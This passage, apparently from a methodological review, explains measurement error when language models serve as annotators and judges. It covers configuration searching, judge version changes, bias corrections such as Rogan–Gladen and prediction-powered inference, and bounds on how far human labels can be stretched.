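That last figure seems to conflict with the paper's warning that a few paraphrased prompts are enough to make almost anything look significant. With the models and prompts tested, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, hidden 98.1% of the real differences, and reversed 68.3% of them.

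The two results measure different things. Let L be 1 if a configuration leads to the wrong conclusion about a hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Then

risk = the average of L over all reasonable configurations

feasibility = the largest L among them

If one configuration in 100 gives a false result, a researcher who picks a configuration at random has a 1% chance of getting that result, but a researcher who tries all 100 will always find it and can report only that one.

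The regression also captures little of a prompt's effect. Its only prompt variables were whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, so two paraphrases in the same style counted as identical. Because accuracy was a separate predictor, much of the harm from a bad prompt appeared as an effect of low accuracy.

A single faulty prompt can make a benchmark result look far more sensitive to the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions with several prompts. Under four of them, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the overall result. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to longer answers, many of which the software cut off. Counting those answers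 as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

Individual labels can also change from one prompt to another when neither prompt has an obvious fault. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, especially in tasks that required interpretation. A majority vote over several prompts only partly stabilised the labels.

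Configurations that produce errors tend to do so on the same hypotheses. When Baumann and colleagues used only the seven best models, with at least five prompts each, some combination of model and prompt produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real one. These models produced false differences about 27% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, the 69.7% would have been close to 100%.

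A researcher who commits to a configuration before seeing any results can't search for a favourable one. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering several configurations in advance and reporting the results of them all. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that its developer has not yet released. Committing in advance makes deliberate manipulation harder but does much less to prevent accidental errors, since a configuration chosen in good faith can still be a bad one.

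### What a hundred human labels can do

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing the risk with a limited number of human labels. They chose the texts for people to label at random, by the model's stated lack of confidence, or by predicting where the model would err. They then analysed the human labels alone, added the model's labels for all other texts, or added them with a statistical correction. When they used model labels, they either picked the model at random, picked it by its accuracy on the human-labelled texts, or defaulted to GPT-4o. These options give 3 × (1 + 2 × 3) = 21 combinations.

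With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the rate of false differences was about 10%. When the researchers combined human and model labels without a correction, it stayed between 30% and 38%. More model labels can't fix this, because they repeat the same systematic error. One of the two corrections tested, confidence-driven inference, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But correction also increased the share of real differences that the analysis missed or reversed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

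The paper's slogan, that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 from a model, applies only to avoiding false differences. Random labels also produced few false differences, and a sample of 100 will miss many real ones because it is small. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk averaged about 20%, the lowest of any method tested.

The comparison also favours human labels by design. The researchers drew the samples from the same labels that defined the correct conclusion, so the samples contained no labelling errors, whereas new annotators would make some. Choosing the model by its accuracy on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

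### Why more items can't remove the judge's share of the error

Messing approaches the problem by estimating how much each choice in an evaluation contributes to the uncertainty of its result. The framework, called total evaluation error, takes its name from survey research, where analysts treat every step from question wording to sampling as a source of error. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

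variance = item / N + judge / M + item-by-judge / (N × M) + prompt / V + remainder / (N × M × V × R)

where N is the number of items, M the number of judges, V the number of prompts and R the number of repeated calls. The item term reflects how much the scored items differ from each other, and the judge term how much some judges are stricter than others overall. The item-by-judge term reflects disagreements about particular items, such as when one judge objects to a medical answer that another accepts.

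The judge term does not contain N. Suppose an evaluation estimates the share of unsafe answers, scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and judges' overall rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ignoring the other terms, the standard errors are as follows.

| Items | Standard error that ignores judges | True standard error, one judge | True standard error, four judges |
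|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.25 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |

With one judge, the true standard error can never fall below 2 points, while the one that ignores judges keeps shrinking.

Messing applied the full model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four chatbots and three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and the item-by-judge term for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%, since a change of wording affected some judges more than others. Three judges are few for estimating how much judges vary, but the combined share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out.

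In the safety evaluation and a similar one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the correct intervals are about two to three times as wide. The problem gets worse with more data. Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, taking the average over three judges and five prompts as the target and computing 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 comparisons, these intervals contained the target about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time.

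Whether an interval should include variation between judges depends on the claim. A developer can leave that variation out when reporting how a particular judge rated particular answers, but must include it when claiming that 6% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for test items, between accuracy on one fixed benchmark and accuracy on all items of that kind.

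Adding judges is a fairly cheap way to reduce this part of the error. For the safety benchmark, Messing's model predicts that three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 5%. The best design is different for MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. Differences between questions are the main source of error there, so adding questions does help.

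Messing stresses that the framework measures reliability, not validity. If all the judges overlook the same kind of harmful answer, the error doesn't appear in any of the framework's terms.

### When a new version replaces the judge

Providers often replace a model with a newer version, and many users keep their prompts and thresholds when they switch. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe the score that a judge gives a text x as

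score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g is a response curve that turns the result into a score. A new version can change any of these, and each change needs a different remedy.

| What changes | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The offset b (moved origin) | All texts shift together and keep their order | Recalibrate using texts of known quality |
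| The weights w (changed order) | Some texts swap places | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| The response curve g becomes flat (lost resolution) | Different texts get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Comparing average scores can miss a change in how much weight the judge gives each criterion. Suppose the old judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3, and the new judge reverses them. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty drops from 6.8 to 5.2, while one with 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty rises from 5.2 to 6.8. The ranking has reversed, but the average is 6 under both judges.

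Zhang and Yang tested three replacements on research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated the submissions' soundness and identified their flaws. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Its last column shows how much more the top 30% of proposals changed than when the same version scored everything twice.

| Replacement | Shift in average score | Rank correlation, old and new | Change in the top 30% | Change beyond a rerun |
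|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma's shift is small enough to be chance.

Gemma's average also does not show that the order of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient with strong ones, so no single offset can correct both. Rerunning either the old or the new Gemma judge changed its selection very little, so nearly all of the 39% comes from replacing the old version with the new one.

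The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when turning that assessment into a score. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on code reviews the same version still distinguished good from bad. The failure therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. The 59% change in the top 30% overstates the effect of the upgrade, because the old version was already unstable from one run to the next.

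The paper uses Qwen as its example of a moved origin, but Qwen fits that description only loosely. Recalibrating on a few dozen proposals from the pool corrected most of the average shift. However, a straight-line conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. The rank correlation between Qwen's two versions was also lower than the correlation between two runs of either version, which by the paper's own criterion indicates that the order changed.

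The new versions might have judged differently because they knew more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new judges from two model families the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions changed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as large an effect. The facts were basic and written by a model, so expert commentary might have a larger effect.

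Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before any replacement. It uses about 48 texts, some known to be sound and some known to be flawed, and asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the texts the same score, or barely separate sound from flawed ones? If so, do not use it.
2. Do the old and new rankings differ more than two runs of the same version do? If so, score everything again or keep the old judge.
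3. Do more than 10% of the texts move across the threshold for acceptance? If so, recalibrate.

The researchers set these limits after seeing some of the data, then tested them on new replacements. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit indicated a need for recalibration. In the audit, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and 12.5% of the texts crossed the threshold. On the full pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the texts crossed, so the audit had identified the right kind of problem but greatly underestimated its size. Recalibration reduced the share of texts that crossed from 33% to 19%.

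Newer judges are not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and neighbouring releases of MiniMax in 18 tests. It found a significant gain in accuracy in only two, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how successive versions of six model lines grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. On the 2019 test set, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another that breaks the task into a set of questions.

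With the simpler prompt, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong in that upgrade. This must be a share of all grades, because 28.0% of the old model's correct grades, as the paper describes it, would be too few to produce so large a drop. The correlation with the human grades fell much less than exact agreement, from 0.61 to 0.56. This suggests that the new model mostly used the scale differently and still ranked the passages in much the same way. If so, recalibration could recover much of the loss. A smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, turned only 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong.

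### What disagreement and agreement can prove

If two instruments give different labels to the same text, and the text has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. This also sets a minimum for their errors. Two models can disagree about a text only if one of them has mislabelled it, so

share of disagreements ≤ error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2

Gemma and the larger gpt-oss model disagreed about half of the Russian news items, so at least one of them must have mislabelled a quarter or more. This follows without any human labels, but the comparison doesn't show which model is worse.

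The argument fails if a text has no single correct label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean think this explains much of the disagreement (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026). They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders, all using the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, except for one older model. On the other seven tasks, both kinds of agreement were much lower. The models also disagreed with each other far more on texts that divided the human coders.

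When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for one task, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. The original instructions had defined too vaguely what was to be measured, a problem metrologists call definitional uncertainty. Two small models did worse, probably because the new instructions were longer and more complicated.

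When some texts remain ambiguous, the paper recommends reporting a range. If 200 of 1,000 texts clearly have a property and another 100 are ambiguous, the share lies between 20% and 30%. A single figure would depend on how the chosen model classifies the ambiguous texts.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the results of Baumann and colleagues. They discarded texts with several human labels if the annotators disagreed, and models still often led to wrong conclusions. Similar rates of agreement also don't make people and models interchangeable. The simulated drug trial showed that the effect of an error depends on which group of texts it falls in, which overall agreement does not measure.

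Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence than disagreement. It rules out errors that affect only one of them, so a result that holds across models from several developers deserves more trust than one from a single model. But comparing instruments cannot reveal an error they all make, and Kohli's nine judges sometimes all made the same one.

The literacy trial may contain a shared error of this kind. Results from all eight models showed that the programme worked, but with an effect smaller than the 0.44 that the human graders had found. Either the models understated the effect or the graders overstated it, and a similar result from a ninth model would not show which.

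## Correcting readings with a sample of human labels: theory and simulation

If people label a sample of the texts, an analyst can estimate the model's errors, including those that all models share, and correct its reading for the whole corpus. Baumann and colleagues tested two such corrections. The theory behind these corrections assumes that the human labels are correct.

Some methods try to correct a judge without human labels. If a judge favours long answers, an analyst can subtract the effect of length from its verdicts, but can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the preference is an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this correction helped only where the reference ratings did not show the same preference. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with the human quality scores at 0.79, and removing the length preference made the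 judge worse at finding the best summaries.

### Solving for the true share

In the example from the start, 20% of a corpus is toxic, and a model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 26% of it. The reading adds up the toxic documents that the model flags and the harmless ones that it flags wrongly. Collecting the terms in the true share, θ, gives

reading = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

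So this model would flag 10% of a corpus that contained nothing toxic, and each percentage point of toxic documents adds J points to the reading, here 0.8. Solving for θ reverses both effects:

θ = (reading + specificity − 1) / J = (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 that marked 1,000 answers, and estimated those two rates from 200 other answers with human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw reading almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

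The same algebra works for scales with more than two grades. The analyst estimates a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items that deserve each grade, then inverts it as a matrix to correct the counts. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids the ends of a six-step scale and 1,000 papers, 250 of which deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 papers on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. But the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the raw one. The method also needs enough human labels for every grade.

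### When the correction adds too much noise

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, an error of one point in the reading becomes 1.25 points. When both are 0.6, it becomes five points. If they add up to 1, the model flags the same share of documents whatever the true share is, so the reading gives no information about the true share.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real case in which J was 0.18. Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning on law questions and marked 69.8% of the answers as correct, when only 30.8% were. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was 21.6%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 50.3%. The interval contains the true rate but is so wide that it rules out few other values of interest.

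The analyst also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and a confidence interval has to include the uncertainty of those estimates. Lee and colleagues use the following approximation, where R is the reading, n the number of documents behind it, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and toxic documents that people labelled:

variance ≈ [ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J²

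Only the term R(1 − R)/n shrinks when the model reads more documents. Suppose 10,000 documents have no human labels and 200 do, and 40 of those 200 are toxic. If the analyst treats the estimated rates as exact, the corrected share appears to be 20%, give or take 1.1 points. The full formula gives a margin of 5.3 points. Even with unlimited unlabelled documents, the margin would be 5.2 points.

The human labels for those 200 documents would alone give 20% with a margin of 5.5 points, so the model's 10,000 readings add almost no precision. With a slightly worse model, the correction would be less precise than the human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal and the labelled documents are a random sample, the correction can be more precise than the human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85% and the true share is not too close to 0 or 1. When both rates are 90%,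 the share must lie between 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against this standard on Chatbot Arena votes. None met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini already met it. They also suggest labelling ten items of each class first, then assigning the remaining labels to whichever class contributes more to the uncertainty. This shortened the intervals in their simulations, but it requires a way to find items of a given class before people have labelled them.

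### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It takes the model's average over the whole corpus and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the labelled sample:

estimate = model's mean on all items + mean of (human − model) on labelled items

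Among 100 typical labelled documents, 20 are toxic. The model misses two of these and wrongly flags eight of the other 80. Counting toxic as 1 and harmless as 0, the human labels add up to 20 and the model's to 26, so the average difference (human minus model) is −0.06. Adding this to the model's average gives an estimate of 0.26 − 0.06 = 0.20.

If the labelled documents are a random sample of the corpus, this estimate is right on average, whatever errors the model makes. The model may do worse on one dialect or on long documents, but the correction works without identifying these weaknesses because the random sample contains such documents in the right proportions. The difference term still varies by chance from sample to sample. With 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled documents, the margin is 4.4 points, compared with 5.3 for Rogan–Gladen.

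The method can still be worse than ignoring the model. If the model's labels are mostly noise, subtracting them from the human labels adds noise to the estimate. The tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's readings a weight λ:

estimate = human mean on labelled items + λ × (model's mean on all items − model's mean on labelled items)

The estimate is the human average when λ = 0 and ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ = 1. In between, we use the model's readings to check whether the labelled sample is typical. If the model flags 30% of the labelled documents but 26% of the corpus, the sample probably contains too many toxic documents, and the human average needs to come down a little.

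The size of the adjustment depends on how well a flag predicts toxicity. In the example, 69% of flagged documents are toxic, against 3% of unflagged ones. Each surplus flagged document in the sample therefore adds an average of about 0.67 surplus toxic ones, and 0.67 is the best value of λ when unlabelled documents are unlimited. If people labelled 23% of this sample toxic, the tuned estimate would be 0.23 − 0.67 × 0.04, or about 20.3%.

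### What each human label is worth

The variance of the tuned estimate depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and model labels. For yes-or-no labels,

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (R(1 − R)) = 0.64 × 0.16 / (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.53

With unlimited unlabelled documents, the tuned method multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ². Each human label is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 2.1

labels used alone, so 100 labels do the work of about 214. The table repeats the calculation for weaker models, still with a true share of 20% and a random labelled sample.

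| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.03 |

A value below 1 means the analyst would do better by averaging the human labels alone. The tuned version is the only one whose value never falls below 1, but it gains very little when the model is poor.

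*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that no regular method does better than the tuned version for yes-or-no labels. In the paper's simulations with both rates at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned ones. For scores with many levels, a flexible curve fitted to the labelled items gives narrower intervals than a single weight if the human average does not rise in a straight line with the judge's score.

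They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% of these as the labelled sample. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.35 to 0.44 |
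| Tuned version | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The tuned intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should, while some intervals around the raw readings never contained it. But an interval computed with the usual formula from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using judges this weak complicated the analysis without making it more precise.

### Calibration borrowed from another system

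All these methods need human labels, and fresh labels for every new chatbot are expensive. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so an analyst might estimate those once and reuse them. This works if the judge has the same error rates on the new material.

Otherwise, the correction can mislead. Suppose two chatbots both give toxic answers 20% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second. As in the earlier dialect example, the readings are 26% and 34%. If the analyst corrects both with the rates from the first chatbot, the second comes out at

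(0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 30%

The false gap has grown from eight points to ten. Using the second chatbot's own specificity would give (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 20%.

The gap grows for a general reason. When two systems share one calibration, the specificity terms cancel in the comparison, which leaves

corrected difference = (reading 2 − reading 1) / J

For any judge better than chance, J lies between 0 and 1, so a shared correction enlarges the raw difference between two systems and can never reverse it. The correction therefore cannot fix the ranking if the judge put the systems in the wrong order.

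Fiedler demonstrated this with answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge saw the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B or Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen's calibration labels, as a team might when comparing a new model with one it has already tested. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

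| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw readings | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| Tuned prediction-powered | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

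In mathematics, the two models were practically equal. The judge recognised 94.7% of Qwen's correct solutions but 88.7% of Gemma's, so the raw readings favoured Qwen by 4.6 points. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.516 increased the gap to 8.9 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero, so a reader would have concluded with some confidence that Qwen was better.

One safeguard is to compare J for the two models before sharing a calibration. In mathematics, the estimated difference in J was −0.119, with an interval from −0.253 to 0.016. Because the interval included zero, the check did not flag a problem. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration. Small checks are generally noisy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of judge calibrations moved between eight subject areas, had only 24 items in each test split and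 interpreted some of its calibration measures only in aggregate.

The warning was clear in biology, where J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference in J was far from zero. Even the tuned method, with separate labels for each model, gave an interval that missed the true difference between the models. Because the judge was so weak on Gemma's answers, the method's estimate for Gemma depended almost entirely on the calibration questions. Gemma probably had a larger lead on those than on the test questions, and reweighting the judge's verdicts could not have corrected for that.

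A raw comparison can also be correct by chance. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the raw difference on engineering questions was +0.012, which matched the true value because the judge had underestimated both models by about the same amount. With a different pair of models, the errors might not have cancelled.

### Why two opposite recommendations can both be right

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the calibration data differ from the test data. Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned prediction-powered method because Rogan–Gladen gives less precise estimates. Their mathematics is consistent, but their recommendations differ because they make different assumptions about how an analyst obtains the labelled sample.

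Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random subset of the data they want to measure. The share of toxic documents in that subset is direct evidence about the share in the corpus. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. Chen and colleagues leave the case where the labelled sample differs from the rest of the data to future work.

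Lee and colleagues consider a different case, in which a team labels one calibration set and keeps using it as new test data arrive. They assume that the true share may change but that sensitivity and specificity do not. Their simulation fixed the test accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while the other methods' estimates shifted towards the calibration accuracy.

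Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen is the same weighted formula as the tuned method, with λ = 1/J, which is 1.25 in the running example. The four methods therefore differ only in how much the estimate changes when the model's reading on the new data differs from its reading on the labelled sample. The table shows their estimates for a new corpus with a reading of 34%, using an old labelled sample with a true share of 20% and a reading of 26%.

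| Method | λ | Estimate for the new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.67 | 25% |
| Prediction-powered | 1 | 28% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 30% |

A reading of 34% has at least two possible explanations. The toxic share may have risen to 30% while the judge's error rates stayed the same, in which case only Rogan–Gladen is right. Or the share may still be 20% and specificity may have dropped to 0.8, as with the second chatbot. In that case, Rogan–Gladen is the furthest off, and the old human average is right only because the true share happens not to have changed. The reading is the same in both cases, so no formula can tell them apart without new labels.

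The more plausible explanation depends on what changed. If the same chatbot answers the same kind of question every week, its rate of toxic answers may change while the judge's errors stay roughly constant. A different chatbot, dialect or answer length is much more likely to change the judge's errors, as the experiments on style and model families found. Reusing a Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is hard to defend in comparisons between systems without checking each one. A fresh random sample of human labels from each system removes the need for that assumption, and the tuned method then makes better use of the labels.

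Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style may change the error rates, and propose estimating a separate correction for each group of texts, such as short and long answers, before averaging. If half of a corpus is in a dialect on which specificity is 0.8, correcting each half with its own rates gives 20% for both. The method needs human labels in every group, and it corrects only for nuisance properties that someone has thought of and recorded.

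### Limiting the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same system, so their method does not address shift. It works as follows:

1. Use the labelled answers to compute a plausible range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate. The default is a 75% interval, which narrows as labels accumulate.
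2. Find the true share, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable, considering only error rates inside those ranges.
3. If the judge reports its confidence, split the answers into groups by confidence, repeat the procedure in each group, and average the results.

One test used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often the chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods, so its typical error was less than 5% lower. With the confidence groups, the mean squared error was more than 30% lower when labels were scarce. Much of this larger gain came from the grouping, which suggests that the judge's reliability varied with its confidence.

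If the analyst fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias does not shrink as the judge evaluates more answers. The advantage in variance over a method without the restriction does shrink, so beyond some sample size the unrestricted method becomes more accurate. Shen and colleagues derive this for rates fixed at single values. The proof does not cover their practical method, which uses ranges computed from the same labels it then analyses.

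A mistake in the assumed sensitivity affects only the toxic share θ of the answers, while a mistake in the assumed false-positive rate affects the remaining 1 − θ. At θ = 20%, a mistake in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected estimate four times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity, and at θ = 1%, 99 times as much. An evaluation of rare failures therefore needs a precise estimate of the false-positive rate above all.

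### A bound on the saving at the frontier

A developer who has just trained a very strong model may have no better model to judge it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves, as its main theorem, that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can make a human label worth more than two used without the judge.

Raw readings can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model matches the key only when it is wrong too, which happens 15 times for A and 10 times for B. A therefore matches the key on 95 questions and B on 90, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking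 reverses completely whenever every tested model gets right every question the judge answers correctly.

High agreement with human labels does not rule out such problems. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, the two are certain to be ranked correctly only when the true gap between them is more than 30 points.

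Correction with human labels can remove the bias, but at a price that depends on ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and random sampling, no unbiased method beats the tuned prediction-powered estimate. So a label can never be worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They then show that ρ² is at most one half when

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ model's true score

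Agreement here means the share of the model's answers on which the judge's mark matches the correct mark.

An example shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each grade 90 of those 100 answers correctly.

| Judge | Wrong answers it rejects | Right answers it rejects | Worth of one human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.0 |
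| Makes both kinds of error equally often | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 1.25 |
| Rejects every wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 1.8 |

The judge that accepts everything has 90% agreement but supplies no information. The best of the three rejects every wrong answer, but its ten mistakes are all right answers that it also rejects, so half of its rejections are false. No judge that errs at least as often as the model can do better. As the model's score approaches 100%, the best possible value rises towards 2 but never reaches it.

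To measure a score of about 90% to within one percentage point, a developer needs roughly 3,460 human labels. Even the best correction under these conditions would require at least about 1,730. That may save a lot of money, but it doesn't reduce the requirement from thousands of expert labels to a hundred.

The toxicity example gave 2.1, slightly above the bound, because it does not meet the condition. Its judge agrees with people on 90% of documents, while only 80% are harmless. In general, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, the bound is 2/ε. In this example ε is one half, so the bound is 4, about twice the actual value of 2.1.

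Dorner and colleagues also computed the largest possible saving in labels from real results. On MMLU, where the judge's answers served as the answer key, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged everyday chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer consistently increased the saving, and raised the factor slightly above two for Llama-3-70B as well. The theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it applies to new judges and models as well as these older ones.

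### Ways around the bound

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, a judge that could not have written the answer can still be more accurate than the model. The developer might also train a specialised evaluator on plentiful examples. And many evaluations are of small, cheap models, for which a much stronger judge is available.

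Choosing which items people label can also help, because the bound assumes random sampling. One option is to split the items into groups, for instance by the judge's confidence, and have people label more items where the judge is least reliable. Within each group, the limit on savings still applies, but it depends on that group's own correlation. In additional experiments by Dorner and colleagues, using the judge rarely improved on ordinary grouped sampling by more than a factor of two for leading models.

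Much larger savings require knowledge from outside the labelled sample. If the analyst somehow knew the judge's error rates exactly, then by a formula from Shen and colleagues each human label would be worth

1 + (unlabelled items / labelled items) × ρ²

With 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled documents in the toxicity example, that is 1 + 50 × 0.53, or about 28, and the margin of error falls to 1.1 points. This smaller margin makes it attractive to borrow a calibration from an earlier system. But if the borrowed specificity is one point too high, the estimate is also about one point too high, an error nearly as large as the margin.

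## What human labels can and cannot anchor: psychometric studies and traceability

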